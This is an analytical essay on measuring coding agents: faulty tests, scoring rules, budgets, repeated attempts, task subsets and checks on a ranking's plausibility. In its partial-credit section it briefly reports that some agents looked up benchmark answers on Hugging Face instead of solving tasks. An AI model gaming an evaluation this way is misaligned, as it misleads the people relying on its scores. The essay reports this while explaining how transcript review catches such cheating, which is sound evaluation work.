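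In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for tests that require more than the task description specifies. They had two language models read each task's description and tests, and counted a task as too strict only if both models flagged it. On tasks that earlier human audits had labelled, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. In one flagged task, the description requires that a web form not crash when someone enters an enormous year, but the test also requires the exact output "0-0-0".

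A model then loosened the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified, and 61% of 2,186 failed solutions passed. Looser tests let more code through whether or not the originals were unfair, so Aggarwal and Hu also had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of failed solutions passed those. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of these failed solutions that the original tests had wrongly rejected.

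*SWE-ABS* regraded only solutions that had passed, so it could only lower scores, while Aggarwal and Hu could only raise scores because they regraded only solutions that had failed. Neither study produced a fully corrected ranking.

The number of changed ranks is also a poor measure of the damage, because almost any change to the tests will reorder the near-ties that *Coding Agents Have Converged* found at the top of SWE-bench Verified. Comparing how much each entry gained or lost is more informative. With looser tests, the top 30 would gain between 33 and 60 tasks each, a range of more than 5 points. In *SWE-ABS*, the leader lost 83 tasks and the runner-up 60. That difference is 1.9 standard errors if the two lost none of the same tasks, and more if they lost some of the same ones. Some of the reordering therefore probably reflects real differences in how often the models' wrong solutions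 had passed the original tests, though this pair stands out partly because it has the largest difference among the top five.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training models, and also found overly strict tests, in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks. It counted tests as too strict only if they rejected an actual alternative fix.

### The benchmark's authors respond

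Scale AI released a second version of SWE-Bench Pro in October 2026. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. They changed instructions to fit the tests rather than loosening the tests. After each repair that followed from a flag, an engineer who hadn't seen the original task had to solve the repaired version from the new text alone. The engineers found no basis for the flag in 45 of the 200 tasks that two AI-assisted audits had flagged.

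The 480 changed tasks are 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. But in 247 of them the main defect was in the grading software or the environment, and many of the repairs to those tasks only stopped the software from running unrelated tests. Unstated requirements, contradictory instructions and weak tests were the main defect in 190 tasks, or 26% of the benchmark, which is close to OpenAI's figure.

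Better tests haven't made the top of the ranking clearer. Claude Opus 5 now solves 99.4% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solves 99.1%, a difference of two tasks (four failures and six). Errors in the old tests had made the benchmark look harder than it was. Without them, the best models score so close to 100% that their scores can differ only slightly.

### Cut-offs and penalties

A scoring rule can distort results even when every test is correct. On Senior SWE-Bench, a solution can't count as "tasteful" if it is at least twice as long as the expert's. Luu found a task where the expert changed 61 lines and GLM-5.2 passed with 121, one line below the cutoff.

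On another task, the expert replaced a single line, which counts as two changes, so the limit is three. Claude Opus 4.7 made what looks like the same fix but spread the new code over four lines for readability, and failed. More attempts would average out random variation in whether a fix lands just above or below the limit, but a model that habitually writes one step per line would keep failing because of its formatting.

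Luu suggests a smooth score such as 2R/(R + N), where R is the length of the expert's solution and N the model's. For the first task, the score is 0.670 at 121 lines and 0.667 at 122. Luu admits that this formula is also arbitrary, but with it a tiny change in the code changes the score only slightly. Running every solution through the same automatic formatter before counting lines would deal with the second case more directly.

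Averaging can cause a similar problem by letting one task determine most of the overall score. SWE-fficiency, the benchmark that compares a model's speedup with an expert's, combines its tasks with a harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/score. It raises any score below 0.001 to 0.001. If a model matches the expert on 99 tasks and gets the minimum on one, its overall score is 100/(99 + 1,000), or about 0.09, compared with 0.99 under an ordinary average.

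*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) found that each entry's ten worst tasks carried 59 to 83% of the weight in its score. Rescoring the same code with a cap on the penalty for any single task changed the rank of six of the eight entries. A harsh penalty may suit a company that must avoid even one disastrous result, but most readers of the table probably don't know that the scoring uses one.

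### What happens when auditors remove tasks

Dropping 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks would leave about 512 and raise the standard error of a 50% score from 1.8 to 2.2 points. In a category of 40 tasks, the same cut would raise it from 7.9 to 9.4 points. Removing a task that every model fails because its tests are impossible takes no information away from a paired comparison. Removing tasks that some models pass and others fail does, while repairing them keeps the sample intact.

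Removing faulty tasks can also favour the model whose failures the auditors examined. Suppose two equal models, A and B, each fail 30 of 100 tasks, ten of them because of faulty tests, and five of those ten are the same for both. If auditors check only A's failures, they remove the ten faulty tasks that A failed. A now has 70 passes out of 90 (78%) and B has 65 (72%), so A leads by 6 points because the five faulty tasks that only B failed are still in the benchmark.

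Part of Scale AI's audit worked this way, examining failures by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. This flagged 39 tasks that the other audit had missed, and Opus 5 now leads the table. A final review of the whole set probably caught some of the faults that hurt other models, but the top entries differ by far fewer than 39 tasks.

Selecting hard tasks by models' failures causes a different problem, because some of those failures are bad luck. Dan and colleagues also publish scores on 51 hard tasks, chosen mainly because at least two of five model families had failed them. If five models each had a 95% chance of solving every one of 642 equally difficult tasks, luck alone would produce about 15 tasks that at least two models failed. The models' average score on those 15 would be 59% in the original runs and 95% if they tried again. Engineers rewrote the instructions for 39 of the 51 tasks after choosing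 them, so the published scores probably come mostly from new attempts. But a model from outside the five families would still have an advantage, because the tasks weren't chosen using any of its failures.

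## What a fixed budget can buy: more tasks, more attempts or more categories

Writing and repairing tasks costs money that an operator could otherwise spend on running models. Suppose an operator already has plenty of sound tasks and can spend $10,000 on attempts that cost $5 each. That buys 2,000 attempts, or 200 for each of ten models. If the operator wants a separate ranking for each of seven programming languages, each model gets about 28 attempts per language. The table assumes a 60% pass rate and a different task for every attempt.

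| What the operator publishes | Attempts behind each score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one score | 2,000 | ±2 points |
| Ten models | 200 | ±7 |
| Ten models in seven languages | 28 | ±18 |
| The same at two effort levels | 14 | ±26 |

Spreading the attempts over seven languages makes a model's score in each language less precise, but not its overall score. The noise in the language scores can make a model look like a specialist in one language when it isn't. Narrowing the error on each language score to ±7 points would cost $70,000, seven times the budget. An operator with $10,000 can still test in all seven languages and publish only the overall ranking.

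### What an attempt costs

The *DeepSWE Benchmark Report*, an unofficial analysis, counts 13,424 attempts on DeepSWE that cost $64,697 in total, an average of $4.82 each. At that price, running one model four times on all 113 tasks costs about $2,200.

Many benchmarks are cheaper. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). Kryukov and Petrov paid $491 for the 504 attempts in their first Rails report. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists what one pass through several benchmarks cost with three leading models in June 2026. *SWE Atlas* (2026) gives prices for answering questions about code and writing tests.

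| Benchmark | Attempts | Total cost | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 13,424 | $64,697 | $4.82 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, nine benchmarks | 21,730 | about $40,000 | $1.84 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 per model | $715–935 per model | $1.43–1.87 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 per model | $641–2,270 per model | $1.24–4.39 |
| Commit0 (writing whole libraries) | 54 per model | $64–674 per model | $1.19–12.48 |
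| SWE Atlas, two task types | 642 per model | – | from about $0.35 to more than $1.90 |
| Agents on Rails | 504 | $491 | $0.97 |

Costs differ widely between models, which an average doesn't show. GPT-5.6 Luna's 63 Rails attempts cost 91 cents, and Claude Opus 5's attempts cost 132 times as much. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that the price per task ranged from 8 cents to $32 on the 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. If every model gets the same number of attempts, a few expensive models use up most of the budget.

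The effort level also affects how many attempts a budget can buy. A forum post, *Should coding-agent benchmarks report task shape, not only aggregate Pass@1?*, compares two levels on DeepSWE. Going from "high" to "max" raised the pass rate from 69.4% to 72.7% and the cost per task from $3.47 to $8.39, so the same budget buys fewer than half as many attempts at "max". On the seven bug-fixing tasks, with four attempts each, the pass rate fell from 64.3% (18 of 28) to 57.1% (16 of 28), but the post's author rightly calls the group too small to support a conclusion.

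Costs copied from another leaderboard can be badly wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* recalculated the costs of 333 runs from their token counts. The typical published figure was right, but one was 11.7 times too high, apparently because the software had counted stored text twice. Costs for OpenAI's o3 were five times too high after a later price cut. A small trial gives a better estimate if its tasks are chosen at random, since cost varies with difficulty. On SWE-bench, attempts at the hardest tasks cost $4.38 on average, compared with $2.59 for tasks of medium difficulty.

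### The best number of attempts per task

Suppose each task costs C to prepare and each attempt costs A. Testing one model K times on each of n tasks costs n(C + KA). If T is the task part of the variance and R the run part, the variance of the score is (T + R/K)/n. Replacing n with budget/(C + KA) gives

variance = (T + R/K)(C + KA)/budget = (TC + RA + TKA + RC/K)/budget

Only the last two terms depend on K. TKA grows with K and RC/K shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

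K = √(RC/(TA))

More attempts per task make sense when a model's results vary a lot between runs or tasks are expensive to prepare, and fewer make sense when attempts are expensive or tasks differ a lot in difficulty. Zhou and colleagues derived this formula and applied it to their LeetCode results, where the task variance is about three times the run variance for the median model. The best number of attempts per task, K, is then about 0.6√(C/A), where C is the cost of preparing a task and A is the cost of an attempt. Five attempts are therefore best when preparing a task costs as much as 70 to 90 attempts.

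They conclude that repeats are worthwhile once a task costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an attempt. Above that ratio, the formula gives a value greater than one, but the number of attempts must be whole. Going from K attempts to K + 1 narrows the margin only if C/A is larger than K(K + 1)T/R. With these results, a second attempt is worthwhile once a task costs about six or seven times as much as an attempt, and a third once it costs about 20 times as much.

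A leaderboard also spreads the cost of each task over all its models, so with M models, C in the formula becomes C/M. If a task costs $500 to write and check and an attempt costs $5, the best number of attempts per task for each model is six when testing one model, two when testing ten, and one when expecting to test 50.

Choosing slightly too many or too few attempts per task hardly matters. In the ten-model example, making one attempt instead of two widens the margin by less than 3%. Zhou and colleagues calculate that making five attempts widens it by 1.3% when 16 would be best, and by 9% when 1.6 would be best. They think the better reason to repeat tasks is to learn how much a model's results vary between attempts, which a single attempt per task can't show. Two or three attempts at some of the tasks are enough for a rough estimate.

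### New tasks or repeats

If the operator has sound tasks to spare, adding them makes an overall score more precise than repeating existing tasks does, because repeats reduce only run-to-run error. The four options below each use 200 attempts by one model, and again assume a 60% pass rate and Zhou and colleagues' median split.

| Tasks | Attempts at each | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | ±6.8 points |
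| 100 | 2 | ±9.0 |
| 50 | 4 | ±12.2 |
| 20 | 10 | ±18.8 |

Repeated attempts are the only option when there are no more tasks, but they improve precision slowly. On 66 tasks, the size of Terminal-Bench 4.0, going from one attempt per task to five lowers the margin of error from about 11.8 to 10.5 points. At $5 an attempt, the extra attempts cost $1,320 per model.

Repeated attempts help much more in a paired comparison of similar models, where most of the task-sampling variance cancels. In Wang's comparison of two versions of one model on SWE-bench Verified, the run-to-run standard error was six times the task-sampling error, so R was 36 times T. With 200 attempts per version, four attempts at each of 50 tasks would give a margin only 4% wider than one attempt at each of 200. Wang calculates that averaging 36 attempts per task could detect a gap about a quarter as large as one attempt per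 task could. At the June 2026 prices above, 36 passes with each of two models would cost $51,000 to $67,000. A company choosing between two training methods may find that worthwhile, but few leaderboard operators could afford it for every pair of models.

An operator can also repeat only some of the tasks. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) tried this on 880 problems from LiveCodeBench with a budget of 1,100 attempts. They ran every problem once and a random 220 of them a second time, then used the number of disagreements between the paired attempts to calculate an interval bounding the score's error. If few pairs disagree, more attempts at the other problems would probably change the score little. For 15 of 16 models and settings, the interval was narrower on average than one from 1,100 attempts picked at random from all the planned runs, and the median reduction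 in width was 30.6%. These intervals cover only the score on the same 880 problems, so they leave out task-sampling error.

### Running only part of a benchmark

Researchers have long tried to save money by picking a small set of tasks that represents the rest. Ndzomga cites the early example of *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo and colleagues, 2024), which estimated language models' scores on large general tests from a few carefully chosen questions. This approach is harder to apply to coding agents because their benchmarks are already small and the harness affects the results.

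Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents passed. Across seven benchmarks, it removed 44 to 70% of the tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 it kept 39 of 89 tasks, and the ranking of 101 agents on those 39 had a correlation of 0.98 with their ranking on all 89, where 1 means the same order. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less reliable when the new agents differed from the earlier ones.

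These results are less impressive than they look. Random sets of the same size also averaged a correlation of 0.98 on Terminal-Bench. Choosing tasks by difficulty mainly protected against an unlucky set, which could lower the correlation to 0.70 on the 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. The subset's attempts also count toward the full score, so some of the same chance variation affects both rankings. The 101 agents differ widely in strength, so most pairs are easy to rank.

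#### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT), which test designers use for school and aptitude exams, gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b. In its simplest form,

chance of passing = 1/(1 + e^(b − θ))

If a model has probability p of passing a task, one attempt provides p(1 − p) units of information about the model's ability. This is largest when p is 50%, which is why Ndzomga keeps tasks of medium difficulty. One task that the model has a 50% chance of passing provides about as much information as five tasks that it has a 95% chance of passing.

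An adaptive test applies this rule by giving a harder task after a pass and an easier one after a failure. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared an adaptive method with its own method, which chooses one set of tasks in advance. A fixed set keeps paired comparisons possible, because every model attempts the same tasks.

Their model also estimates how sharply each task separates strong agents from weak ones, and it learns from summaries of how earlier agents worked, such as which files they explored. It then picks the most informative tasks at each level of difficulty. Selecting tasks for information alone tends to produce a set of hard, similar tasks, which makes the predicted scores less accurate.

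With 10% of the tasks from four versions of SWE-bench, the method predicted agents' full scores with an average error of 4.1 points and ranked about 94% of pairs of agents correctly. It did better than the adaptive method and the other IRT methods tested. But by the usual formula, a simple random sample of the same size would have an average error of at most about 5 points, so the method saves fewer tasks than the 10% figure suggests.

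*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) sets a stricter test. A partial run must agree with the full benchmark on which of two agents is better, with at most 5% wrong verdicts in each direction and at most 25% of comparisons left undecided. It must also include tasks from every group, such as every software project, because an agent that wins on one project may lose on others. Meeting these conditions took 15% of the tasks in AppWorld, which tests agents that operate apps, and 90% of those in SWE-bench Verified. For SWE-bench Lite, even 95% wasn't enough.

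Huang's result is consistent with Duan and colleagues'. A ranking can be 94% right because most pairs are far apart, but separating the close pairs, which readers care about most, still takes nearly every task. Part of the difficulty on SWE-bench Lite came from the rule about groups, since 75% of the tasks were enough when Huang allowed each group to be one task short.

#### Stopping an attempt early

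An operator can also keep all the tasks and stop some attempts early. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent that fixed a bug at step 23 and then spent 22 more steps testing the fix. Their software monitors each attempt and stops it once a pass or a failure looks nearly certain, based on how earlier agents behaved. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35% of attempts, which saved 26% of all steps, and its predictions were 95% accurate.

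The predictions shifted each agent's pass rate by 1.1 points on average. If cost falls in proportion to the number of steps, the savings would pay for 35% more tasks and lower a margin of 6.8 points to about 5.9. The smaller margin is worth the added error on a small benchmark or during development. At the top of SWE-bench Verified, adjacent agents are typically one task apart, so an error of 1.1 points could change their order, and more attempts wouldn't remove that error.

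### Signal, noise and the value of a single task

Companies that train models also have limited budgets, so they compare training data on small models and hope that the best choice will also be best for a large one. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a benchmark useful for such decisions.

They define signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of similar-sized models, divided by the group's average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), divided by the average of those scores. The ratio of signal to noise predicted how often small models ranked two sets of training data in the same order as large models did, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks. Neither measure predicted this on its own.

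Heineman and colleagues then tried three ways to raise the ratio. They kept only the parts of a benchmark with the best ratios, averaged each model's score over several checkpoints, and replaced pass rates with a continuous measure called bits per byte. Bits per byte is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length, so lower values are better.

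| Change | Benchmark | Agreement between small and large models |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the best 16 subjects | MMLU | up 2.6 points |
| Average several checkpoints | average of 30 benchmarks | 68.9% to 71.3% |
| Use bits per byte | average of 30 benchmarks | 77.0% to 83.7% |
| Use bits per byte | HumanEval | 74.3% to 95.7% |
| Use bits per byte | MBPP, short Python exercises | 68.3% to 95.3% |

The largest gains were on coding and maths problems that small models nearly always fail. On MBPP, the ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8. When pass rates are near zero, they give almost no information, but bits per byte still shows which model came closer to the correct answer.

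Leaderboards can't easily copy this. Companies with closed models often don't reveal the probabilities, and a model can assign the reference answer a high probability and still write a program that fails. The noise measure also leaves out task-sampling error, because every checkpoint answers the same questions.

The evidence for dropping bad parts of a benchmark is weaker. Heineman and colleagues support their claim that a low ratio points to faulty questions by noting that 10 of the 20 MMLU subjects with the most errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But MMLU has only 57 subjects, so about seven would be expected to overlap by chance.

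Wang objects to judging tasks individually before dealing with run-to-run error. If a strong model fails a task that a weak one passes, the task may be faulty, or the strong model may have been unlucky. With few attempts, neither IRT nor a filter can separate these two cases. Suppose ten equally good agents try a task once, each with an 80% chance of passing. There is a 32% chance that seven or fewer pass, which would wrongly put the task in Ndzomga's medium band.

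Ndzomga considers five to ten earlier agents enough for a first selection, since a task wrongly included near the edge of the band does little harm. That is reasonable for a working set that the operator will revise later. Before calling a task bad or removing it permanently, the operator needs repeated attempts or someone to read the task.

### Sending more attempts to close contests

Giving every model the same number of attempts wastes money on models that are clearly behind. In successive halving, every model gets the same small budget, the worse half are dropped, and the rest share the next round's money. With $10,000 and ten models, an operator could run all ten on 50 tasks, the best five on another 100, and the best two on another 500. This uses 2,000 attempts, the same total as giving each model 200. By Wang's rule of thumb, the smallest significant gap between the two finalists falls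 from 6.8 points to 3.8.

The finalists reached the final round partly through luck, so it is fairer to compare them on the last 500 tasks alone. The smallest significant gap is then 4.3 points. After only 50 tasks, however, a gap must be nearly 14 points to be significant, so the best model could be eliminated in an early round if it is only slightly better than the rest.

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* tested this method by replaying old results from 34 agents, each a combination of model and harness, on 48 SWE-bench tasks. Running every agent on every task cost $5,400. The goal was to find, 80% of the time, an agent within a price limit whose score wasn't significantly different from the best agent's within that limit. Successive halving reached that goal for $354, while running all the agents on randomly chosen tasks took $756.

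The goal is lenient, because 40% of the pairs on those tasks didn't differ significantly even with all the data. With a quarter of the full budget, the method picked the top-scoring affordable agent only 60.5% of the time, though its choices scored an average of 1.4 points below that agent. The replay also assumed that the evaluator knew the price of each attempt in advance. Successive halving was the cheapest method, or tied for cheapest, on all seven benchmarks with that knowledge, but was the cheapest on only four without it.

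Someone choosing a model to buy should probably accept those limits for such a large saving. Readers of a public leaderboard, however, may want to know about a cheap model that was dropped after 50 tasks. If the operator publishes all ten scores in one table, the table should include the number of attempts behind each score.

### Precision on narrow work

An operator could also spend the whole budget on one kind of task and get a precise pass rate for that kind alone. Suppose a model's true pass rate varies between kinds of programming work with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the operator wants to estimate its average over all of them. One attempt at each of 200 tasks of one kind gives a margin of about ±21 points, and even unlimited tasks of that kind would only lower it to ±20. One attempt at each of 20 tasks from ten kinds, also 200 attempts in total, gives ±9.

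Kapoor and colleagues chose nine benchmarks from four areas partly for this reason. They found that only two of the nine had ever been used to test at least four of their models in the same harness. Covering more areas also takes more preparation. Before they built shared software, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week.

Whether to spend the budget on more categories depends on the reader. A team that writes only Rails applications learns more from 200 Rails tasks than from 20 Rails tasks and 180 others. Readers of a general leaderboard do many kinds of work, and for most of them a moderately precise score on varied tasks is probably more useful than a very precise score on bug fixes in Python.

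### Partial credit

Recording only a pass or a fail is especially wasteful when tasks are long. FrontierSWE, which grades attempts on a scale instead, allows up to 20 hours for each attempt, so one model's 170 attempts can take up to 3,400 hours. Epoch AI reports that the benchmark publishes the best and worst of a model's five attempts as well as the average.

Suppose every task has five requirements, and a model's chance of meeting each is independent of the others. The table shows how many attempts per model, on separate tasks, it takes to detect the difference between two models with 80% power.

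| Chance of meeting each requirement | Attempts if all five must be met | Attempts with credit for each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 85% | 178 | 136 |
| 60% and 50% | 370 | 77 |

Partial credit helps most when models rarely finish a task. The gain will be smaller in practice because requirements tend to fail together. For example, a program that doesn't start meets none of them. All-or-nothing scoring may hide real differences on SciCode, a set of 65 scientific programming tasks. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* ignored the credit that SciCode gives for solving parts of a task, and found no significant difference within any of the 703 pairs of entries after correcting for multiple comparisons.

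Partial credit may rank the less useful model higher. If one model meets four of five requirements on every task and another meets all five on half the tasks and none on the rest, the first scores 80% and the second 50%. A customer who needs finished programs would still be much better off with the second model, because the first would not finish any.

Scoring a task by the share of tests passed is particularly risky. SWE-bench tasks include tests that already pass before the model changes the code, to check that a change breaks nothing else. If a task has 95 such tests and five that test the bug fix, a model that changes nothing scores 95%. Credit should go only to new behaviour, and a requirement with ten tests shouldn't count ten times as much as a requirement with one. If a language model awards the credit instead, inconsistent grading adds noise.

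The logs of attempts, which the operator has already paid for, can also reveal problems that neither a pass rate nor partial credit would show. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to help search the logs from four benchmarks. They found that some agents had looked for the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, instead of solving the task. They also found a harness that had leaked answers to the models, and they threw out its results.

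## Checking whether a ranking is plausible

Readers sometimes doubt a leaderboard's ranking, as when a small Qwen model came first in Python on Gert Labs' filtered leaderboard. The ranking may be due to luck or a fault in the tests, or the readers may be wrong about the models. The table lists checks, starting with those that need only published scores and ending with the most expensive.

| Check | Data it needs | What it can detect |
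|---|---|---|
| Attempt counts | Number of tasks and attempts behind each score | Scores too thin to support any claim |
| Pairs whose order is fairly well known | Scores for a few such pairs | Noise or faults large enough to upset easy comparisons |
| Split-half agreement | Every model's result on every task | How much the ranking depends on the choice of tasks |
| Other benchmarks | Scores for the same models elsewhere | An order peculiar to one benchmark |
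| Transcripts | Logs of the attempts | Refusals, broken tests, memorized answers |
| Fresh attempts | The tasks, the harness and a budget | Luck in the original runs |

### Attempt counts and known pairs

A surprising score based on ten attempts needs no further investigation. A large count settles less, especially if the attempts cover only 20 tasks.

The next check compares pairs such as a model and the cheaper, weaker version that the same company sells. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* ranks one such pair in the wrong order. In OpenAI's Codex harness, GPT-5.4 nano solved 52.1% of the tasks and the larger GPT-5.4 mini solved 50.7%. OpenAI's figures put mini 2 points ahead. If that is the true gap and the run covered all 731 public tasks, Wang's rule of thumb gives a standard error of 1.8 points for the measured gap, so nano would score higher about one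 time in seven. The reversal is therefore weak evidence of a fault, but it does show that one run can't reliably order models 2 points apart.

In the same results, the full-sized GPT-5.4 led nano by 13.1 points in a plain command-line harness but by only 2.6 in Codex. Those gaps differ by about four standard errors, so the harness probably affects how far apart the models appear, even though GPT-5.4 ranked first in both.

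Checking several pairs of models is a better test than checking one. If the true gap in each pair is 10 points and the standard error is 5, about 2% of pairs will be reversed by chance. Three reversals in ten separate pairs would happen by chance in only about one in 800 benchmarks, so they would point to a fault in the benchmark or a mistaken belief about the models. A benchmark can still pass this test with its top five models in a random order, because the test only covers pairs with large gaps.

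### Comparing two halves of a benchmark

Split-half agreement measures how consistent a benchmark's scores are across its own tasks. An analyst randomly divides the tasks into two halves, scores every model on each half, and calculates the correlation between the two sets of scores. All attempts at a task must stay in the same half, because having the same task in both halves would inflate the correlation.

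Each half has only half the tasks, so their correlation r understates how reliable the whole benchmark is. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

reliability of the whole = 2r/(1 + r)

If the halves correlate at 0.5, the whole benchmark has a reliability of 0.67, so two-thirds of the variance between the models' scores reflects real differences and one-third is luck. The correlation also depends on how the problems happen to be split, so it is better to average over many splits. Splitting can't reveal a fault that affects both halves, such as a harness that suits one company's models, and such a fault can even raise the correlation between them.

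### Why two noisy benchmarks can't agree perfectly

Suppose two benchmarks measure exactly the same ability. Their rankings will still differ, because luck moves the scores on each. Write a model's score on the first as X = T + E, where T is its true pass rate and E is luck, and its score on the second as Y = U + F in the same way. The reliability of the first benchmark is

R₁ = Var(T)/Var(X)

and R₂ is the same ratio for the second. If luck on one benchmark has nothing to do with luck on the other, only the true parts vary together, so Cov(X, Y) = Cov(T, U). Dividing by the standard deviations of X and Y gives

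correlation of scores = correlation of true pass rates × √(R₁R₂)

The correlation of true pass rates can't exceed 1, so the ceiling is √(R₁R₂). Charles Spearman published this relationship in 1904.

Take benchmarks of 100 and 66 tasks, with one attempt per task and pass rates near 50%. By Wang's rule, a gap between two models has a standard error of 5.0 points on the first and 6.2 on the second. Each model contributes half of the variance, which is 12.5 squared points on the first benchmark and 18.9 on the second. If the models' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the true variance is 25, and

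R₁ = 25/(25 + 12.5) = 0.67
R₂ = 25/(25 + 18.9) = 0.57
ceiling = √(0.67 × 0.57) = 0.62

The ceiling depends heavily on which models are in the comparison.

| Standard deviation of the true pass rates | Ceiling on the correlation |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.37 |
| 5 points | 0.62 |
| 10 points | 0.86 |
| 20 points | 0.96 |

A correlation of 0.5 between these benchmarks would be poor agreement for a mixed group of old and new models. For a group of similarly capable models with a ceiling of 0.62, it would suggest that the true pass rates correlate at about 0.5/0.62, or 0.81. Dividing by the ceiling gives only a rough correction when there are few models. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.86, and the corrected value can come out above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

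### How far real benchmarks agree

In *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks of coding, maths, reasoning and other skills. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, and 0.73 overall. Some pairs had only five models in common, and with five models an observed correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.98.

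The models also spanned several years, which raises the correlations. One benchmark in the set covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and Epoch AI notes that models so far apart rank similarly on almost any test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive, but its data also cover a wide range of models, from 2019 to 2025. Like the last row of the table above, this kind of agreement is weak evidence of whether two benchmarks will agree on this month's best models.

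*Before They Can Solve* (2026) ranks the same ten models on two coding benchmarks. Kimi K2 comes fourth on SWE-bench Verified and eighth on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Gemma 4 26B comes ninth and sixth. These two differences alone mean the rank correlation can be at most about 0.83, which is still high, but someone choosing between Kimi K2 and its neighbours would reach quite different conclusions depending on which benchmark they used.

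#### Epoch AI's combined index

Averaging over many benchmarks cancels some of the noise in each. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with a model much like the item response theory described earlier, with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks:

predicted score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the language model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI requires results on at least four benchmarks for each model.

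| Model | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | 156.4–165.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.3 | 154.6–165.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 149.0 | 145.8–155.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 146.5 | 143.6–152.3 |

These figures from Epoch AI help identify pairs of models whose order is known. For example, GPT-5.5 is clearly above GPT-5.4 nano, so a coding benchmark that ranked them the other way around would need an explanation. The index can't be used to order the top three models.

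Individual benchmarks' correlations with the index range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Part of that agreement is automatic, because each benchmark is one of the index's inputs. To check a benchmark fairly, an analyst would have to recalculate the index without it.

Some disagreement between benchmarks reflects real differences between models rather than noise. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI found that one general component explained about half of the variation in models' benchmark scores. A second component, of borderline significance, was associated with better scores on agentic tasks and worse scores on vision and advanced maths. The five models at one end of this second component were all Claude models, and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI.

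Epoch AI also calculates the index from software benchmarks alone. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude do better on this version than on the general one. So if a Claude model ranks higher on a coding benchmark than on a general index, noise is not the most likely reason. The software version can be noisy too, since Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks per model (*Domain-specific ECI*).

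### Reading transcripts and running new attempts

Transcripts can explain a surprising ranking when scores alone can't. Anthropic ran FrontierBench, a 74-task successor to Terminal-Bench 2.1, for the Claude Opus 5 system card. Opus 5 scored 44.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.5%, but Claude Fable 5 scored only 33.7% despite costing twice as much per token as Opus 5. The transcripts show that Anthropic's safety filters intervened in 26% of Fable 5's attempts and passed the work to the older Opus 4.8, which scored 18.7% on its own.

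If those attempts succeeded as often as Opus 4.8 usually does, Fable 5 passed about 39% of the remaining attempts. That would put it ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol but still behind Opus 5. This estimate assumes that the filters intervened on tasks of average difficulty, which may be wrong. The 33.7% figure is more useful for a customer who faces the same filters.

Transcripts can also show that a result is real but narrow. Luu asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write a decoder for the zstd compressed file format in many programming languages, and Clojure did badly. At medium effort, 36 of the 40 Clojure programs failed tests because they used the same conversion, which rejects byte values from 128 to 255. That is too many failures to plausibly blame on chance. But the mistake matters mainly in programs that handle raw bytes, and Luu found that Clojure did much better in a test that involved converting documents.

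New attempts can test whether a surprising result was luck. The original attempts shouldn't count, because their unusual result prompted the test. Repeating the same tasks tests for run-to-run luck, but testing whether the result depends on the choice of tasks requires new ones. Either test can require many attempts when the gap is small. If GPT-5.4 mini really leads nano by 2 points, detecting that with 80% power takes about 4,900 attempts by each model, or nearly seven complete runs of SWE-bench Pro each.

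### Luu's case against two leaderboards

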